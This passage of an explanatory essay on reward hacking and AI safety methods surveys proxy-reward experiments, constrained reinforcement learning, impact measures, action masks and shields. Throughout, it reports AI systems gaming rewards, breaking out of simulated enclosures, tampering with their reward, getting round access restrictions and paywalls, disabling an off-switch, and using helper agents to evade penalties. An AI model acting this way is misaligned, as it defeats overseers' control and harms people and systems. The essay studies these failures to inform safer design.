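| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
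| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to misaligned behaviour, and in four of those five the change was sudden. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, in which the agent passes some threshold of capability, adopts a different kind of policy, and the true reward drops sharply.

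The clearest case involves cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks let their car merge, which slowed the others a little. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which can raise the average speed even though that car never finishes its commute. With nineteen cars on the highway and one on the ramp, for example, the average is 27 metres per second if the last car merges and everybody slows to 27. If it stays stopped while the rest keep going at 30, the average is 28.5.

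Engineers who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen ordinary merging and had little reason to expect anything else. Checking whether the proxy and true rewards were correlated would not have helped much either, because in most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the two had a clear positive correlation and agents still hacked the proxy.

Like the expense assistant, the agent in the epidemic simulator had only three actions: tighten the rules, loosen them or leave them alone. Agents with larger networks tightened the rules early, which kept intensive-care use low and the rules mild on average. But this was politically damaging, because people faced restrictions before they saw much illness. The larger networks needed no extra action to find this policy, so limiting an agent to a few actions doesn't by itself prevent it from exploiting a flawed reward as it gets better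 at finding policies.

Pan and colleagues also tested three other kinds of capability, each in only one simulator. In the traffic simulator, true reward dropped when cars could accelerate in finer steps. This is direct evidence that a richer choice of actions can do harm, but finer control of a pedal is a much smaller change than giving an office assistant access to email. In the epidemic simulator, more accurate infection data slightly lowered the true reward.

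In the remaining test, Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on Riverraid, using a proxy reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. This proxy did no harm as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose at first and then fell. A proxy that is safe as one kind of capability increases can therefore become unsafe as another does.

The penalty for shooting had better results. Larger networks flew more skilfully, shot less and survived longer. Their game scores also rose because they collected points for passing checkpoints. Some agents still found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running.

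Pan and colleagues built the flaws in deliberately, so five out of nine doesn't tell us how often real rewards fail. Some of the results also depend on what counts as the true reward. In the diabetes case, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. This counts as misaligned because the true reward was the cost to a patient with little money, though many doctors would have chosen the proxy, health risk, instead. Still, the experiment showed that the same reward can pass every test on a weak agent and fail on a stronger one.

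### Language models in the same loop

Pan's networks learned each task from scratch, whereas language models start with a lot of knowledge, including some idea of what people usually want. We might therefore expect language models to recognize a badly designed bonus. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested this in small grid games that researchers designed in 2017 for simpler agents.

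In the game Boat Race, a boat earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The designers want it to complete laps, and a hidden score measures whether it does. Çağatan and Zhao trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible points. At every size, the models learned to step onto one arrow tile, step back and repeat. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the visible score settled at about 22 and the hidden score ended near 0, when good laps would have earned nearly 50. Before training, the models played badly but showed no such gap between the two scores, so the training produced it.

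Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, because the models found the shuttling trick at once and never tried a lap. Their figures suggest another reason, which is that laps scored little more than shuttling. A much larger model, which completed laps without any training on the game, earned a visible score of only about 24, so a model that switched from shuttling to laps would have gained about two points.

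A potential-based bonus would give the boat no net reward for shuttling or for completing a lap, because both bring it back to where it started. Designers who want laps have to reward them separately, and shaping can then help the boat find its way around the course.

In another of the games, the visible score penalizes a forbidden shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always penalizes it. Increasing model size from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised the hidden score from about 10 to about 25, excluding one smaller model that failed to learn. The visible score also rose by about 15, so the gap did not close. Prompts that urged a model to explore delayed the unsafe policy but did not prevent it.

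### Does a bigger model hack less?

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats it as a general rule that agents get better at finding flaws in their rewards as they become more capable. Some recent evidence suggests the opposite, at least for model size.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. Their crudest reward depended only on the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. The share of outputs that a larger model classed as reward hacking fell from 42.6% in a model with 2 billion parameters to 33.2% with 4 billion, 19.1% with 8 billion and 18.3% with 32 billion.

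That is a large improvement, but most of it had already occurred by 8 billion parameters. The largest model also gave worse answers after this training than before it in 54.9% of comparisons. Hacking was even more common among outputs whose reward had gone up, which suggests the training was creating bad behaviour and not just failing to remove it.

Changing the reward helped more than enlarging the model. Yao and colleagues tried a reward that also compared keywords with a reference answer. The average quality of the smallest model's answers rose by 0.21 points on a ten-point scale with this reward, while the largest model's fell by 0.64 with the crude reward. The model that judged the answers came from the same family as the models being trained, so it may miss some of the same flaws, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

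They then added extra reward for citing evidence in the image and penalties for making it up, which amounts to reward shaping. When a keyword check decided what counted as evidence, hacking by the smallest model rose from 25.5% to 27.7% on clear cases and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous ones. Hacking fell on a separate set of questions about charts, where a capable model judged the evidence. The extra reward gave the model another thing to fake, so it helped only when the checker was hard to fool.

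The contrast with Pan's results may be because a large pretrained model can earn more of its reward without the shortcut that a small one needs. Nobody has tested this directly. But Yao and colleagues found that a better training algorithm can increase hacking, the opposite of a bigger model's effect. In a stress test, they gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else. The algorithm that reached a high reward fastest in the smallest model produced hacking rates of 67% to 68% across three model sizes, compared with 48% to 53% for the slowest.

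Results for coding agents are also mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that the stronger models they tested had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, but one agent asked to write a compiler instead produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up memorised test inputs.

### Cheating that spreads beyond training

A trick that a model learns in one training task might stay in that task. A model that learns to work out what its grader rewards, and to act on that, is more worrying because it would do so in any situation it treated as graded. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking.

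Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a possible early sign. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model. A reward meant to encourage honesty had led the model to add too many caveats. The model had also begun addressing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer.

By August, Anthropic had tested how far such habits could spread. It trained one of its larger models on 80 of its own training environments that models had hacked during real training or that its reviewers had found hackable. It then put the model through simulated security incidents and other tests, in which a second language model made up the result of every action.

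The trained model tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack simulated systems belonging to Anthropic and other companies. It would also tamper with its own reward function and give advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. Anthropic ran the security simulations on the version of the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

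The earlier version of the model serves as a control, so this is good evidence that training on hackable rewards can cause serious misconduct elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the model trained on a high concentration of bad environments and the announcement gives no failure rates. Anthropic suspects that flaws left in its normal training contributed to real incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during tests, but it has not shown this, and it does not think cheating was the only cause.

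Anthropic's account of its own checks shows how hard it is to maintain good rewards at scale. By spring 2026, it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from hackable rewards to broken tasks. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic also found that training aimed directly at good conduct could substantially reduce reward hacking, but in September it wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

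### Two recent remedies

Two papers from 2026 propose ways to train on a flawed reward without the agent exploiting it, and both offer some mathematics in support.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin, where a cleaning robot can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward uses a sensor that counts cells with no visible dirt, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. In a preliminary check with hand-written policies, covering all the dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor and carrying it to the bin scored 23.9.

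Osei trained an agent on the sensor's reward and added a potential-based bonus for moving toward dirt or, when the agent was carrying dirt, toward the bin. The agent covered dirt and delivered none to the bin. The bonus could help it reach the dirt, but the sensor's reward still determined what it learned to do there.

The remedy subtracts 2 points whenever the robot covers dirt, and again if it is still carrying dirt when time runs out. Osei proved that in this grid:

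gain on the sensor = dirt delivered + number of penalties

The proof goes through the three places dirt can be once the sensor no longer detects it: in the bin, under a rug or still with the robot. With the penalties, the agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. Its sensor gain was 3, so it must also have picked up one unit without delivering it and incurred one penalty. Osei, however, describes the final policy as free of such cases.

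The penalties may not be the only cause of the improvement. The improved agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, newer data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent began returning to its old behaviour.

If the designers can enforce a hard limit of K penalties, Osei's formula does guarantee that the dirt delivered will fall short of the sensor gain by at most K. Osei did not test a hard limit, and a robot that does nothing would satisfy it. More importantly, the guarantee depends on a small environment in which the designers already know every way to fool the sensor. If the robot could also throw dirt out of a window, the sensor gain would rise with no delivery and no penalty, and the formula would be false.

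Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tries to do without such a list. The idea is to trust a reward less when there is disagreement about it. The agent keeps five separate estimates of each action's value, and three simulated people also rate the action. With Singha's settings, the agent scores an action as:

average estimated value / (1 + σ_m + σ_h)

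σ_m is the spread of the five estimates, and σ_h is the spread of the three ratings. If a tempting action has an estimated value of 4 and each spread is 0.5, its score falls to 2, and the agent may choose a different action.

On a ten-by-ten grid with three traps that gave a misleading reward, this method cut visits to the traps by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274 over the last hundred episodes. In another grid test, the average true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0 but stayed negative, so the agent still did not do the job well. Singha also reports that the gap between observed and true return shrank from 77.6 to 3.2, but the returns in the same table give a gap of 13.1.

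Singha's proof shows that learning with discounted rewards settles on a single set of values, but not that those values lead to good behaviour. To reach that conclusion, Singha assumes that disagreement is greater where the reward is more wrong. The experiment's design guaranteed this, because one simulated rater was programmed to be especially erratic at the traps.

Singha also tested the method on simulated walking robots without planted traps. Standard agents reached returns of about 350, while Singha's stayed near 110, close to the return of a reference policy trained to move smoothly. Singha takes the higher returns as a sign that the standard agents were exploiting the simulator. That may be right, but a high return alone doesn't establish it.

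The method can therefore run outside small environments, but it works only when the raters or the assistant's estimates disagree about the bad rewards. In the expense example, all three raters might reasonably mistake a closed claim for a settled one. Once the assistant has marked enough claims as duplicates, its five estimates will agree as well. Both spreads are then close to zero, so the trick keeps nearly all of its 500 points.

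## Do lists of prohibitions hold when an agent has many routes to its goal?

With a constraint list, designers don't have to assign a weight to every harm in advance. If the expense assistant's reward covers both closed claims and wrongful payments, the designers must decide how many closed claims make up for one wrongful payment. With a list, they can write "at most 25 approvals a month without a receipt" and train the assistant to find the best policy within that limit. The list consists of mathematical limits for agents trained by reinforcement learning, and usually of instructions in ordinary words for language-model agents.

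### Limits written as mathematics

The states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning make up what mathematicians call a Markov decision process. The constrained version adds a cost function c, which gives the amount of some harm that each action does in each state, and a limit d on the total. For a single harm, *CRAX* sets out the problem as:

maximise V(π) while keeping C(π) ≤ d

V(π) is again the expected total reward of policy π, now discounted, and C(π) is its discounted expected total cost:

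C(π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γc(s₁, a₁) + γ²c(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The policy has to meet the limit from every starting state. A longer list adds more costs, each with its own limit.

A common way to solve this uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on each unit of cost. The agent trains to maximise V(π) − λ(C(π) − d). After each round of training, the algorithm measures the cost and changes the price:

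new λ = λ + η(C(π) − d), or 0 if that would be negative

Here η is a small number that sets how fast the penalty changes. When the agent exceeds the limit, the penalty rises and the next round of training pushes the agent towards safer behaviour. The penalty falls when the agent stays under the limit, which lets it take more risk.

Suppose 100 claims arrive each month without a receipt. The assistant earns 1 point for approving one and 0.4 for chasing the receipt, which takes longer. The limit is 25 approvals without a receipt, and η is 0.01, so the penalty per approval changes by 0.01 for each approval over or under the limit. The penalty starts at zero, and the assistant approves all 100 claims. This is 75 over the limit, so the penalty rises to 0.75. Approving a claim now earns only 0.25, so the assistant chases every receipt. It is now 25 under the limit, the penalty falls to 0.50, and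 the assistant goes back to approving every claim.

The price then jumps to 1.25 and takes three months to fall back to 0.50. From then on, the assistant approves 100 claims without a receipt every fourth month and none in between. This averages exactly 25 a month, but every fourth month the assistant approves four times the limit. Real algorithms change the policy more gradually, and with smaller steps the price would settle near 0.60, where approving and chasing earn the same. The assistant could then approve 25 claims and chase 75, for 55 points, the best score within the limit.

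### How well do agents obey the limits?

*Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for studying safe exploration. It also introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which robots do simple tasks while avoiding hazards. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that two well-known constrained algorithms learned two Safety Gym tasks but broke the safety limits during training, and kept breaking them after their policies had settled.

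CRAX, a faster successor from 2026, has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. A policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode stays below 25. The table shows the share of tasks on which each method was safe and how often, out of 24 combinations of task and level, it earned the highest reward of any safe method.

| Method | Treatment of cost | Safe, easiest level | Safe, hardest level | Safe, all levels | Highest safe reward |
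|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 25% | 0% | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 88% | 25% | 50% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Lagrange multiplier | 88% | 100% | 96% | 2 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 62% | 75% | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Small policy changes with bounded cost | 75% | 88% | 83% | 6 |

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward worked about as well as the multiplier on the easiest level and far worse on the hardest. A penalty that suits one task can be too small for another, while the multiplier adjusts automatically. This is an advantage of constraint lists over penalties that designers fix in advance.

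The multiplier method was the safest but seldom earned the most reward, perhaps partly because it was poorly tuned. On the block-pushing task, changing one general training setting raised its reward from somewhere between 25 and 34 to about 81, more than FOCOPS earned.

The limit of 25 is also fairly generous. If each step in violation adds 1 to the cost, a robot that spends 24 steps per episode breaking the rule still counts as safe. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to 0 in its own tests because it aims for policies that almost never violate a constraint. When *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) did the same on Safety Gym, the Lagrangian methods could not reach a reasonable reward, which it attributes to unstable training. One reason may be the formula for the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier). Cost is never negative, so with a limit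 of 0 the weight can rise but never fall, and every accident during early exploration makes the agent permanently more cautious.

### Harms without a cost function

The harder levels of the CRAX benchmark add hazards, moving targets or tighter restrictions, but the designers have already specified everything the robot must avoid. The benchmark therefore tests how well an agent obeys a list, not whether the list is complete.

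In the block-pushing task, the robot incurs a cost when it touches a hazard, but the block can pass through hazards freely. This is harmless in the simulation because hazards don't damage the block. But if engineers reused this cost function for a warehouse robot pushing a crate of glasses, the robot could break every glass while staying within its cost limit.

Violations also have to be measurable. In another task, a robot arm must avoid flat hazards, and the simulator checks for contact at a set of points along the arm. The arm could touch a hazard small enough to fit between two points without the simulator detecting it. The simulator at least has the location of every hazard, which designers outside a simulation rarely have.

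A harm that has no cost function doesn't enter the optimisation. If two policies both stay within the limits, the algorithm selects the one with more reward, however much unlisted harm it does. A limit can even push the agent towards an unlisted harm. For example, if the expense assistant gains access to the payment system, it can use another budget to pay a claim that has no receipt. This earns 1 point and adds nothing to the count of approvals. While the penalty on approvals is zero, this is no better than pressing approve, but as soon as the penalty rises, using the other budget becomes the best option.

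The assistant then pays all 100 claims that way. The measured cost drops to zero, and the monthly report shows perfect compliance. The only warning sign is the reward of 100, since the best policy that respects the purpose of the limit earns 55. Designers who had calculated the 55 beforehand would know something was wrong, but they can seldom calculate it for a complicated task.

### Rules written in words

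Language-model agents usually receive their prohibitions as text, such as "do not pay anyone without approval". Unless someone has turned the rule into a cost function, no penalty increases when the agent breaks it. The agent has to work out what the rule covers and then follow it. Training may not have encouraged this, and in Shen's experiments, training on task reward alone discouraged it.

People also respect many restrictions that no list mentions. For example, an employer doesn't need to tell a researcher not to bypass a database's paywall. Recent evidence from real websites suggests that language-model agents do not yet respect such unstated restrictions reliably.

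Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and working around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. The models also used link-shortening services to get around limits in their tool for fetching web pages, and they submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, when they should not have.

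Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic was investigating its own products and did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. The report therefore shows that such conduct happens, but not how often. Most of the cases came from a transcript review that began in July 2026 with cybersecurity tests and later covered other runs in which a model could have reached the internet.

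In three of the four categories, the agent met a barrier and found a way round it, much as one would expect from the argument about nearest unblocked strategies. The forms are a different problem, because submitting a form is an ordinary part of office work and a rule against it would stop the agent from booking a train. Whether a particular form is acceptable depends on who will read it and whether the contents are true.

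Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. According to Rijo, the company says the tools blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases, and an agent with a browser has many other routes to its goal.

### Could an agent learn what a patch is for?

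Designers had trouble patching loopholes in rules long before language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required players to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders, so that damaged ships could swap places with fresh ones at the rear. The organisers changed the rules to slow the swap, but Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new design included a ship that sank itself when damaged to keep the fleet agile.

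Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, has proposed that an agent should treat each new prohibition as an example of what people want to forbid. He imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid breaking white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and after they forbid that, a red one. A robot that reads each prohibition literally could keep breaking vases as long as there are new colours. Armstrong would have it infer from what the prohibitions have in common that it shouldn't break vases.

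Even the first patch requires some learning of this kind. To obey "don't break white vases", the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and under any light, and nobody can write complete instructions for doing that. Armstrong proposes extending this learning from the objects a rule mentions to the rule's purpose.

Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely explanations. Either people object to every broken vase, or they object only to some colours, with a one-half chance for each colour. A complaint about a new colour is twice as likely under the first explanation, so each one doubles the odds of that explanation. After complaints about five colours, the odds are 32 to 1. The robot then has good reason to leave a green vase alone, even though no patch mentions green.

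A preference for simple explanations would also help, since "any vase" is simpler than a list of colours. Many machine-learning systems seem to have a preference like this, which may be why they often handle new examples well. But the simplest explanation is not always the one people want. If people reward a robot by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be simpler than a full description of what they were rewarding.

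The patches also come only from breakages that somebody noticed, so they fit the rule "don't break vases" and the rule "don't break vases where anyone will notice" equally well. No number of further complaints would change the odds between these two rules. From patches against false duplicate labels and the unused account, the expense assistant could learn to settle claims honestly, or only to avoid misconduct that the auditors check for. Armstrong recognises a similar danger, that the agent might learn to manipulate the people who write the patches.

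He hopes that an agent given enough varied patches might infer restrictions that have little in common with any of them, such as a rule against imprisoning children. It is an open question whether patches can ever be varied enough for that.

An agent could also understand a restriction without obeying it, so Armstrong's method needs the inferred rule to limit what the agent does, as a cost limit would. Shen's experiments offer some support for this, because training with a penalty for broken requirements carried over to unseen tasks. But those tasks stated their requirements, so the model didn't have to infer them from a history of patches.

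### Penalising side effects in general

Another response is to replace the list of harms with an impact measure, which penalises large effects of any kind. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced one called attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals.

The designers supply some auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the total reward it could still collect for that goal after taking action a in state s. It compares this with Qᵢ(s, ∅), where ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the new reward, here with n goals and a weight k, as:

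R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (k/n) × [ |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)| ]

For example, an office assistant is about to overwrite a list of suppliers. Its three auxiliary goals are to order stationery, book a room and send invoices. It could score 10, 8 and 6 on these goals if it does nothing, but 4, 8 and 0 if it overwrites the list. The changes are 6, 0 and 6, which average 4. If k is 0.5, the penalty is 2 points, without anyone having to write a rule about supplier lists. Overwriting the list is therefore worthwhile only if it earns more than 2 points for the assistant's real task.

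Random goals can work because many goals depend on the same things. Spilling paint in a factory gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, probably including the one the designers failed to specify. In one small grid, five random goals were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, since an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. But Turner and colleagues found that comparing outcomes over a single step could miss this. In their example, an agent has two steps in which to disable the switch before it is shut down, and an auxiliary goal gives it 1 point for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch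 on the next. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of only 1 point, even though the agent would be shut down if it kept doing nothing. The simplest version of their agent disabled the switch. They suggest comparing outcomes several steps ahead, which requires the agent to have a model of its environment.

### Results in SafeLife

The first tests of impact measures used grids with a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder setting based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. It concluded that impact measures needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments like this one.

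Six months later, Turner and colleagues tried the penalty with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The agent earned points for creating grey cells or removing red ones. Its reward did not depend on green cells, so they measured side effects by the damage to green patterns. The table compares this agent with one trained on the same task without the penalty.

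| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | Higher | 28% of the ordinary agent's |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 111% of the ordinary agent's | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. A cruder penalty for any change to the grid led to fewer side effects in some of the still environments, but when yellow cells appeared at random, an agent trained with it usually earned no reward. Attainable utility preservation works better there because it compares acting with not acting, and the yellow cells appear in either case.

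The size of the benefit is less certain. In a separate set of runs on the easy task, the agent with the standard settings caused just over half the side effects of the ordinary agent, rather than 28%. Side effects also tended to increase as the agent trained on a wider variety of environments, although they stayed below the ordinary agent's. This is a concern for general systems, which meet far more variety than these agents did. Strengthening the penalty is not a simple fix, because beyond a certain point the agent stopped moving.

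### Acting through a helper

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (February 2020), Armstrong argues that an agent can undermine impact penalties by building a second agent. The penalty applies only to the first agent, based on how much its actions differ from doing nothing. Once the second agent exists, the first can do nothing at every step and receive no penalty, while the second can pursue the original goal by any means.

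The agent may incur penalties while it builds the helper. Suppose the expense assistant loses 200 points writing a script that marks every claim a duplicate. The script then closes 500 claims a day, compared with 40 for honest work, so the assistant recovers the 200 points on the first day. An assistant that can write and schedule programs can already build a simple helper like this.

A large enough penalty for building the helper would prevent this, so much depends on how small an agent can keep that penalty. Armstrong has shown that an agent can build a helper with little penalty in some situations. He expects a superintelligent agent to manage this in most situations, since nobody has proved that it can't. In his *Appendix* on how a helper could become powerful, he adds that a powerful helper has many ways to control what the first agent can expect to achieve, and so to keep the first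 agent's penalty very low.

Armstrong thought a helper would mostly neutralise attainable utility preservation, but not relative reachability, a measure that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. This is because a helper can hide a gain in power more easily than it can restore lost options. Turner has rejected the broader suspicion that simple impact measures must fail in complex environments, and points to evidence that they scale well. The SafeLife results support him on complexity, but the agents could only move and create or destroy cells, and the tasks weren't designed to test whether an agent would build a helper.

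### Where a list is enough

A list can be enough when an agent has few routes to a harmful result, as the three-button assistant does.

A list of prohibitions can still work if the harm shows up on the same measurement whichever route the agent takes. One CRAX task sets a speed limit for a walking robot. The robot may discover a gait that nobody imagined, but it still incurs the cost if it goes too fast. The company could likewise limit the total number of euros that leave all its accounts without a receipt, instead of the number of times the assistant presses approve. That limit would cover both the other budget and a script, because the money counts whoever sends it. Armstrong's objection therefore has much less force against a cost on results than against a penalty on the agent's own actions.

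The company's existing rules differ in the same way. An assistant can get round the €500 rule for single claims by splitting a large claim into smaller ones. The €3,000 monthly limit still applies to their total, provided it covers every payment to the employee. The company must also take that total from records the assistant can't edit, such as the bank's.

Many harms can't be measured this way. A bank statement shows how much money left the account, but no instrument can detect whether an email misled a manager or whether a form should not have been sent. Designers can write rules about these things, but someone has to judge each case, and the number of cases grows as the agent does more.

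An average limit doesn't suit harms that are unacceptable even once, however well they are measured. A limit of 25 dinners without receipts a month may be sensible, but even an occasional leak of the payroll file is too many. Designers have to block such actions before they happen.

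## How far can blocking unsafe actions go?

An action mask removes forbidden actions from the options an agent can choose, so the agent can't take them even at the start of training. A cost limit instead trains the agent to break a rule less often.

Game-playing programs have used masks for years, mostly to save time. In a complicated game, most actions are impossible at any given moment, such as buying an item without enough gold, and a mask blocks them. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) explains how blocking those actions affects learning.

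### What a masked agent doesn't learn

A neural network gives each action a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of action i = exp(scoreᵢ) / [exp(score₁) + exp(score₂) + …]

Huang and Ontañón's example has four actions, each with a score of 1 and therefore a probability of 0.25. The agent picks action 1 and receives a reward of 1. The learning algorithm then changes the scores in proportion to a gradient, raising the score of action 1 and lowering the others. To mask action 3, the software replaces its score with a huge negative number before applying softmax.

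| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, no mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, no mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability, action 3 masked | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient, action 3 masked | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

Huang and Ontañón proved that the masked gradient is a correct gradient for the masked policy, so the agent learns its task properly. But the gradient for action 3 is zero, and that action's score before masking is still 1.

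Suppose the algorithm adds the masked gradient to the scores once, and the designers then remove the mask. The scores are now 1.67, 0.67, 1 and 0.67, which gives action 3 a probability of 23%. Actions 2 and 4, which the designers always allowed, have 16% each. In a real network the actions share most of their weights, so action 3's score may drift up or down during training, but the mask doesn't train the network to lower it.

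### Taking the mask away

Huang and Ontañón tested this in μRTS, a small strategy game in which a worker collects resources. The agent earns 1 point for picking up a resource and another for bringing it back to base, and a game lasts at most 200 steps. The agent gives an order by naming the square of the unit it wants to command. Usually only two squares hold a unit it can command, so a random choice of square is valid one time in 8 on a 4×4 map and one time in 288 on a 24×24 map.

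Some agents trained with a mask that blocked invalid choices of unit and attack target. Others trained without a mask and received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. Huang and Ontañón also ran the masked agents without the mask after training. The table gives average points per game over four runs. For the agents trained without a mask, it shows the result with the best of the four penalties on each map.

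| Map | Mask | Best penalty | Mask removed | Invalid unit choices per game, mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 1 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 | 150 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map. Most of the penalised agents learned to stop making invalid choices, but they collected hardly anything. Even on the smallest map, agents given a penalty of 1 point made no invalid choices but earned nothing.

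The masked agents scored 40 on every map. Without the mask, their scores fell to between 17 and 34, and on the 16×16 map they spent most of the game giving orders to squares that held no unit they could command.

Huang and Ontañón count this partial performance as a success, since on the three larger maps these agents still did far better than any agent trained with penalties. That is a fair reading for a game, where an invalid move, such as an order to an empty square, only wastes a turn. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often an agent would do something harmful without its mask. It does show that a mask can stop an agent from taking any blocked action throughout training without the agent learning to avoid those actions.

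An agent's attempt rate is how often it tries a forbidden action, and its effect rate is how often the forbidden result comes about. A working mask brings the effect rate to zero, but this doesn't indicate what the attempt rate would be without the mask.

In a recent follow-up, *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the network. They trained agents on Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, and compared the network's internal activity in states where an action was valid with its activity in states where it wasn't. In masked agents, activity in the two kinds of state had a correlation of 0.8 or more, so the network hardly distinguished them.

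Zabounidis and colleagues then also trained the network to predict which actions were valid, and the correlation fell to about 0.4. When they replaced the true mask with the network's own predictions, this agent's score fell from 48.8 to 43.2. The score of an agent trained with the mask alone fell from 45.6 to −0.9. That agent's network had not been trained to make such predictions, so a bad predicted mask may explain part of the drop.

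They also explain why agents that train without a mask struggle. An agent in a corridor learns that "descend" does nothing there. Because the network shares its weights across states, the agent also becomes less likely to choose "descend" at a staircase. In Craftax, the action's probability at staircases fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 before the agent had much chance to use it. Training without a mask can therefore teach an agent to avoid an action even where it is useful, but an agent trained with a mask may not learn to avoid the action at all.

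Zabounidis and colleagues train a network to predict which actions are valid, meaning both possible and safe, which rules out walking into lava. This remedy is promising, but the network learns from correct labels for every action in every training state, and designers who can't build an action mask can't supply those labels either.

### How a shield chooses what to block

The expense assistant's mask only has to look up whether a receipt exists. In other settings, the harm comes several steps after the action that made it unavoidable. A drone that flies into a narrow gap may be safe at first but unable to avoid a wall when the wind rises. A shield is a mask that software computes from a mathematical model of the environment, so it can account for such delayed harm.

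*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using the example of a delivery drone. The designers first model the environment as a set of states, here the squares of a map, and specify the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Flying north might take the drone north or, in a south-west wind, north-east into a building. The designers then state a safety property, such as "the drone never hits a building".

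Next, the software computes the risk of every action in every state. In the form that Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use, slightly simplified, this is:

risk(s, a) = P(s₁ | s, a) × m(s₁) + P(s₂ | s, a) × m(s₂) + …

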